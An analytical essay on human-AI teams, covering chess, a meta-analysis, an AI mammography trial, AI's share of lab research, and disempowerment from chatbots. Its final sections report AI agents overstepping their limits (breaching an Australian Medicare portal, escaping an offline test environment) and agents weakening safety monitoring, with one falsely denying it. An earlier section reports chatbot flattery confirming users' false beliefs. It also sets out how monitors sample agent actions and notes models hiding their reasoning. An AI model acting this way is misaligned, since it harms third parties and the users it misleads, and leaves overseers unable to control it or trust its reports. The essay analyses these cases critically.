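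When Edwards became world correspondence chess champion in 2022, he won only two games in the final and drew fourteen. One of the losers made a clerical error in registering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one ordinary win among the 120 games that didn't involve that second player. In one of his draws, Edwards manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent push a pawn one square. He thought he could force it forward again, but not within fifty moves, and chess rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

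These draws don't prove that the human players contribute nothing. Two equally good teams would draw most of their games whether their skill came from people or from engines, and no engine entered on its own. But days of human thought rarely gave one player an edge over another with much the same software. Few researchers are now looking for such an edge. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of recent chess research, found that only seven of 84 groups of related studies measured what people and AI achieve together, and none of the seven involved a language model.

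Some people expect the same to happen everywhere. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, because the person will soon be only a liability. One reader replied that chess is a poor guide because its players have limited options and can see the whole board. The objection is fair, but the reason people stopped helping in chess mostly isn't specific to the game.

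### When it pays to overrule a program

Suppose a doctor and a program check the same 100 scans for cancer. The doctor is wrong about 20 and the program about 10. Together they can do better than the program alone only if the doctor is right about some of the scans the program gets wrong. If the program's 10 mistakes are all among the doctor's 20, she can't correct any of them.

Now suppose the doctor and the program never make the same mistake. They disagree about 30 scans, and one of them is right each time. The doctor makes the final decision. If she rightly overrules the program $r$ times and wrongly overrules it $w$ times, the team gets $90 + r - w$ scans right. It beats the program alone only if $r$ is larger than $w$.

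A doctor who can't tell which disagreements to trust might overrule the program in half of them. She then corrects 5 mistakes but changes 10 correct answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 85 right, compared with 80 for her alone and 90 for the program alone.

When a better judge disagrees with the program, she might overrule 70 percent of its mistakes and only 20 percent of its correct answers. The team then gets 93, more than either gets alone. The table shows what happens, on average, if the program improves while her skill stays the same.

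| Program alone | Doctor alone | Mistakes she corrects | Good answers she spoils | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 7 | 4 | 93 |
| 95 | 80 | 3.5 | 4 | 94.5 |
| 98 | 80 | 1.4 | 4 | 95.4 |

As the program improves, the doctor and program working together also improve, but they fall behind the program alone. This is because the doctor has fewer mistakes to catch but can still wrongly overrule just as many good answers. To keep up, she would have to get better at judging the program's answers as it improved, even though its remaining mistakes may be the hardest to spot.

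In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) found a similar pattern in simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program acting as manager chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

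When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 percent of the points and Leela 35 percent. Choosing between them at random gave a score in between. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 48 to 50 percent, depending on how deeply the engine analysed. A manager that learned by trial and error which partner to choose in which positions reached 54 percent, even without access to the moves the partners recommended.

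Skill at chess alone did not make the engine a good manager. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 94 percent by playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it chose moves that it could have followed up well but its weaker partners could not. A surgeon can make the same mistake by planning an operation that a trainee lacks the skill to carry out.

They then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both managers still improved on Leela when the gap in strength between it and Maia was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. An idealised manager that could predict everyone's replies, including the opponent's, still gained a good deal by using Maia sparingly. Part of this gain probably comes from knowing how the opponent will reply, which no real manager does. So a much weaker partner may help on a few important moves, but only if someone knows which moves those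 are.

### Experiments with people

The broadest early evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

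On average, the teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever member was better alone ($g = -0.23$). They also did worse than that member on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options ($g = -0.27$). They seemed to do better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), but there were only 34 such results, and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

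The team beat both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with ($g = 0.46$), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the doctor does with her scans.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55 percent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, and the two together 69 percent.

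If people and AI made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong about only 5 percent of the birds ($0.19 \times 0.27$), and at least one would be right about the other 95 percent. The same calculation for the reviews gives 88 percent. Both teams could then have beaten their better member by a wide margin, but only the people who knew something about birds could tell when to trust themselves. Real mistakes probably overlap more, because some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both people and AI.

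Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than their better member ($g = -0.35$). If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a $g$ of $-0.35$ means that a random team result would beat a random result from the better member about 40 percent of the time. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teams have not necessarily become worse.

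The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably missing. Models have improved quickly, so, going by the doctor's table, people may now add even less on tasks where the AI was already ahead.

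More encouragingly for Brooks, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work than when both gave a complete answer. In 2024 only three experiments had divided the work this way, too few to settle the question. The newer evidence is stronger, but it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because researchers may have divided it mainly in tasks that suited teamwork.

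### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast-cancer screening in Sweden shows how useful it can be to divide work between radiologists and AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted scans into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read, and it helped the radiologists detect cancers.

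Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. ecancer describes this as a 12 percent reduction, but a difference of about eleven women could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, and it did.

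This is a good reason to use AI in screening, but it does not support Brooks's claim. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and never tested AI alone. The program by itself might have done better or worse than the combination. Testing that ethically would be hard, because it would mean sending women home based on the results of a program that might be wrong. Researchers could record the program's results without acting on them. But if it flagged a scan that the radiologists cleared, nobody would know whether the woman had cancer unless doctors examined her further or she fell ill.

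### Brain implants since 2000

Brooks expected people to get ahead through surgery, but none of these experiments involved surgery. His forecasts about medical implants have held up better than his forecast about schools. Cochlear implants had thousands of users in 2000, and more than a million devices had been fitted by 2022. Retina chips have been less successful. One reached the market in the 2010s, but its maker stopped producing it and left users without support. In a trial reported in 2025, a newer chip helped most participants with advanced macular degeneration to read letters again.

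Implants that pick up brain signals are much rarer. By the end of 2023, only a few dozen people had received one in long-term trials. Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, and more people have joined trials since then. Most participants are paralysed and use the implants to move a cursor, type or speak. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported results from two women who had lost the ability to speak clearly. As the women tried to talk, software turned their brain signals into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

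These results are remarkable for the people concerned, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Someone who can type again can use a computer as other people do, but that doesn't put her ahead of the computer. The implant that Brooks imagined schoolchildren switching off before an exam would have had to give a healthy person knowledge or skill she lacked. No such device is in ordinary use, so his claim has not yet been tested with implants.

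In 2010 Brooks still expected an "Augmented Olympics" and arguments about the definition of "human" that would be far bigger than those about drugs in sport. He was forecasting thirty years ahead, to 2040.

### Merging as a safeguard

Several prominent people in technology still hope that merging with machines will keep humans from falling behind. Ray Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers. Musk argues that people take in information quickly but are slow to express it through speech and typing, and that an implant could make this faster. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for, and that it had already begun with phones that tell people what to do. It is hard to see how that kind of merger would protect people.

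A faster connection would help when time is short. In León, Kasparov and Topalov played against the clock and could consult their programs only briefly. But correspondence players have days for each move and still struggle to improve on their engines, because it is hard to know when the engine is wrong. A faster connection would not solve that. Likewise, if an implant delivered the program's answer straight to the doctor's brain, she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

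An implant might also change the brain enough to improve a person's judgement. Kurzweil hopes for something like this, and nobody can rule it out. But if the new judgement came from software in the implant, the same software could presumably run without the person. Brooks's robot-people keep some abilities of their own, but these are useful only if they do something the machines can't and the robot-people know when to use them. In chess, people once supplied a different point of view from the program's, but other programs now do that.

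The biological part of the combination may also become the slowest. Suppose a program does a job in 100 steps of one second each, and a person spends a minute checking every tenth step. The job takes 700 seconds, including 600 seconds of checking. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 610 seconds. An implant that doubled the person's speed would reduce this to 310 seconds, but the program alone would finish in ten. A company competing on speed would want the person to check fewer steps, and eventually none.

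This is a serious objection to merging as a way to win a race, but a weaker one if the person is there for another purpose. In the last row of the doctor's table, she corrects 1.4 mistakes and makes 4 correct answers wrong, so a hospital that counted every error equally would do without her. But suppose she catches missed cancers and adds unnecessary follow-up tests, and a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test. Her corrections then prevent as much harm as 14 unnecessary tests would do, and she adds only 4, so patients are better off if she stays.

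Someone whose job is to stop a machine from pursuing the wrong goal likewise doesn't need to be better than the machine at its task. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for this when they say that the right test can be whether the person and machine together beat the person alone, if full automation is unsafe or the AI does not share human values. But the person does need to recognise when something has gone wrong, which is harder if the machine hides its reasoning, as some unreleased models have done in internal tests.

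## What the use of AI shows about dependence and about machines acting on their own

In most experiments on human-AI teams, researchers decide beforehand that a person will have the final say. Employees at the companies that build AI instead decide every day how much to leave to the machines, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published figures on this. People who expect humans and machines to grow together can cite these figures. In the same months, the companies also described AI agents doing things that nobody had told them to do, which people who fear a takeover can cite.

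### Who writes the code and who steers

Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, engineers each added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and they increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a large set of changes. The prospectus also does not give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without corrections.

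The two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of the code and both figures count the same thing, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much code a day as in 2024, even though engineers now do less of the writing. So either Claude's share is well above 90 percent or the figures count different things. More code also isn't always better code. Anthropic took the numbers from its own records and stood to benefit from them, since it sells a programming agent and was about to sell shares.

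Counting code also doesn't show who decides what the code is for. Anthropic tried to measure this in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. People were therefore still closely directing Claude in more than 64 percent of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous.

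Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Google DeepMind's figures look much lower. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that AI writes more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but that engineers handed only 11.9 percent of code changes entirely to AI in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. A person checked every change before release.

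These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a new search function, rejects the first version and corrects three lines of the second. The AI has written nearly all the code, but the engineer was still needed to get it right. Her work raises the share of code that AI writes, and it is also part of the 88 percent.

DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Its internal index of model quality rose about 30 percent faster after 1 April than before, but the difference could be due to chance. These findings come from a safety report, and a company benefits from finding that its risk is low. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said of the same model that Gemini was helping to create the next Gemini. Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such self-improvement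 a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in six weeks, but executives promoting a product also have a reason to make its progress sound dramatic.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring model training and 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from staff changing which tasks they handed over as the agents got better. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

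OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's newest models, according to a second iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas. One researcher who works on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

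People outside the AI companies seem to divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes people will keep directing the work, but it also makes a loss of expertise more serious. Decisions about how to do a task can be important too. In a triage program, the choice of which records to use could determine who sees a doctor first.

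Outsiders know less. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study that the research institute RAND paid for itself, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also criticises the leading companies for not reporting systematically on how much of their research AI does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has investigated Anthropic from the inside. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models are now advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI does some of the research. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't judge how long the acceleration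 might continue.

### How hard it would be to stop

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their programming agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of the people on their team and 30 percent of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, and people often exaggerate in such surveys. Still, a team willing to give up that much to keep its agents is unlikely to switch them off over a minor problem.

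Anthropic's accounts suggest similar dependence. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April 2026 the company's own use of Claude has been worth more each month than its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The calculation uses customer prices, and running Claude presumably costs Anthropic less. The total is also a rough measure of how much work Claude does, because an agent that takes a needlessly long route to an answer adds to it.

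People also need to notice when something goes wrong. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, nearly six for each of the 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another program reads the records afterwards and picks out about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

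According to Business Today, the program picks out one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so people see at most about one record in a million through this system. Engineers see more because they also review their own agents' work. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Anthropic has people checking the monitoring programs, but they rely on those programs to choose which records they see.

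Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company also warns that its measurements arrive late, so it might discover a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

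### Jobs that nobody was hired to do

Dependence on machines would be harder to reverse if fewer people learned to do the work. In November 2026 Axios reported on a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than to layoffs.

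The figures support naming AI as a possible cause, but nothing stronger. A shortfall against a trend shows that something changed, but not why. Companies may have hired too many office workers during the pandemic, or stopped hiring because borrowing became more expensive, or the old trend may have been ending anyway. To identify the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar occupations that differ in how much of the work AI can do, and check whether the gap between them opened when companies began to use it.

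Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which employment among young software developers had fallen 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. The drop is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but a hiring boom in technology also ended in late 2022. Anthropic grew from 940 employees to 5,300 in less than two years while Claude was taking over its coding, but a fast-growing company can hire people even if its product lets its customers do without them.

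Whatever the cause, a lack of job openings is harder for people to resist than the loss of jobs they already have. The English weavers who smashed power looms knew which machines had put them out of work. A graduate who gets no reply to her applications can't tell whether a program does the job she wanted, someone else got it, or the company never advertised it.

### What happens in conversations with Claude

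The theory of gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a conversation seldom reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they graded in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

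| Category | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many personal decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

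Severe reality distortion occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Potential disempowerment of at least moderate severity was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. It occurred in less than 1 percent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

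Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, and Claude told them what to say, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent such messages immediately regretted it and said the words were not their own. By contrast, most people who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed continued to believe it.

Reality distortion in these conversations usually came from flattery. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and a company that trains for approval may teach a model to agree too readily. These conversations don't look like a contest between two sides, and nobody involved needs to want power over the user. The company's interest can still conflict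 with the user's, since a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear may keep them as customers.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

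At the time of the study, two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which would like the rates to be low. Another, Raymond Douglas, helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so he has a stake in its theory. Claude also did the grading. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one step of those given by human graders, but the scale has only four steps, so random guesses would be that close between half and three quarters of the time. This measure also counts it as agreement when one grader chooses moderate and the other severe, so the rates for severe cases are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

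The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because they include only people who mentioned the harm in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message the next morning may not come back to tell Claude. Reading single conversations also makes it hard to see a habit that develops over a year.

The study can't measure institutional dependence. It covers consumers, and by its definition a person can be fully empowered while a program decides whether she gets a mortgage, as long as she understands her situation and acts on her own values. Sharma and colleagues see a possible connection through work. If teams of people and AI produce things faster than anyone else, but those things don't reflect the people's values, the economy could drift away from what people want before machines compete with them directly.

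### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. It began with six, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. By 16 October Fortune counted 19, most of them from May or June. The 19 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in its own tests are a separate count. The rise from six to 19 in a month reflects when OpenAI published the cases rather than how often its agents misbehaved.

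The most serious publicly known case outside the industry involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Other cases happened during tests. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI agent that reached the internet from a test environment meant to be offline. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during tests in January. The company discovered this only in August,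 although it had already checked for such incidents.

On 20 October, ABC News reported two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Google's experience makes it plausible that over-persistence is the usual cause. Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million tasks by its programming agents and attributed most of the events its monitors flagged to agents that misread an instruction or tried too hard to achieve the user's goal. A company that sells agents will prefer this explanation to a sinister one. The explanation also doesn't cover all the flagged events, and the rest may matter more.

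The agents in these cases worked well in one sense, because they overcame obstacles, some of which people had put there on purpose. This makes the incidents different from the malfunctions of a mere tool, such as a lift that gets stuck between floors. A safety engineer who looked only for parts that fail would miss the danger, since a more capable agent could cause more of these incidents.

The word "rebel" doesn't fit any better. A rebel has a cause that outlasts any one task and knows whose authority he rejects. None of the published cases shows an agent with such a cause, and in many of them the agent seems to have been trying to finish its assigned work. The false denial is the hardest case to explain that way. It could come from training that rewards answers people find acceptable, or from something closer to an aim of avoiding supervision, and one sentence from an agent isn't enough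 evidence to tell which.

A closer comparison for an AI agent is a builder who knocks through the neighbour's wall to finish an extension by the Friday he promised. He isn't rebelling against his customer, but he isn't just a tool either. The neighbour can sue the builder, who might also feel ashamed, but an agent can't pay damages, so the responsibility stays with the company that built it or the one that set it to work.

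It is unclear how common such behaviour is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out for each published case. The reports may earn OpenAI some trust, but they also embarrass it, which is a reason to take the admissions seriously. The list may still be incomplete, because OpenAI chose what to publish. A company can also miss a case without hiding anything, as Anthropic did when it took seven months to find its own incident.

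### Insiders that act on their own

The figures on delegation support part of Rodney Brooks's prediction that humans and machines would merge. At the leading AI companies, dividing the code into human and machine parts no longer makes much sense. But the merger has come through institutional dependence rather than implants, and people still have conflicting interests. An engineer at Anthropic gains from a program that does her routine work, while a graduate elsewhere may find that nobody needs her to learn that work.

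The incidents support the takeover scenario's claim that an agent can do things nobody in charge of it wants, but not the idea that the agent must belong to an opposing side. OpenAI's agents were working for OpenAI when they weakened its monitoring, and they could do so because the company had let them work inside its systems. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who secretly took control of one could influence the AI systems the company builds next.

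In the Medicare case, the Australian government had a complaint against OpenAI over the actions of OpenAI's agent, but for three months the government did not know this. Both were victims of the agent in the sense that it had acted outside its instructions, but framing the case as "humans against machines" would put them on the same side and leave out the government's complaint.

Dependence also makes an unruly agent harder to deal with. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could pause part of its work for a while, but a company whose staff would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep their agents would find it much harder to stop all its agents. In a report quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, Anthropic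 has warned that rare faults could also pass from one generation of AI to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The agents would spread such faults just by doing the work people had given them.
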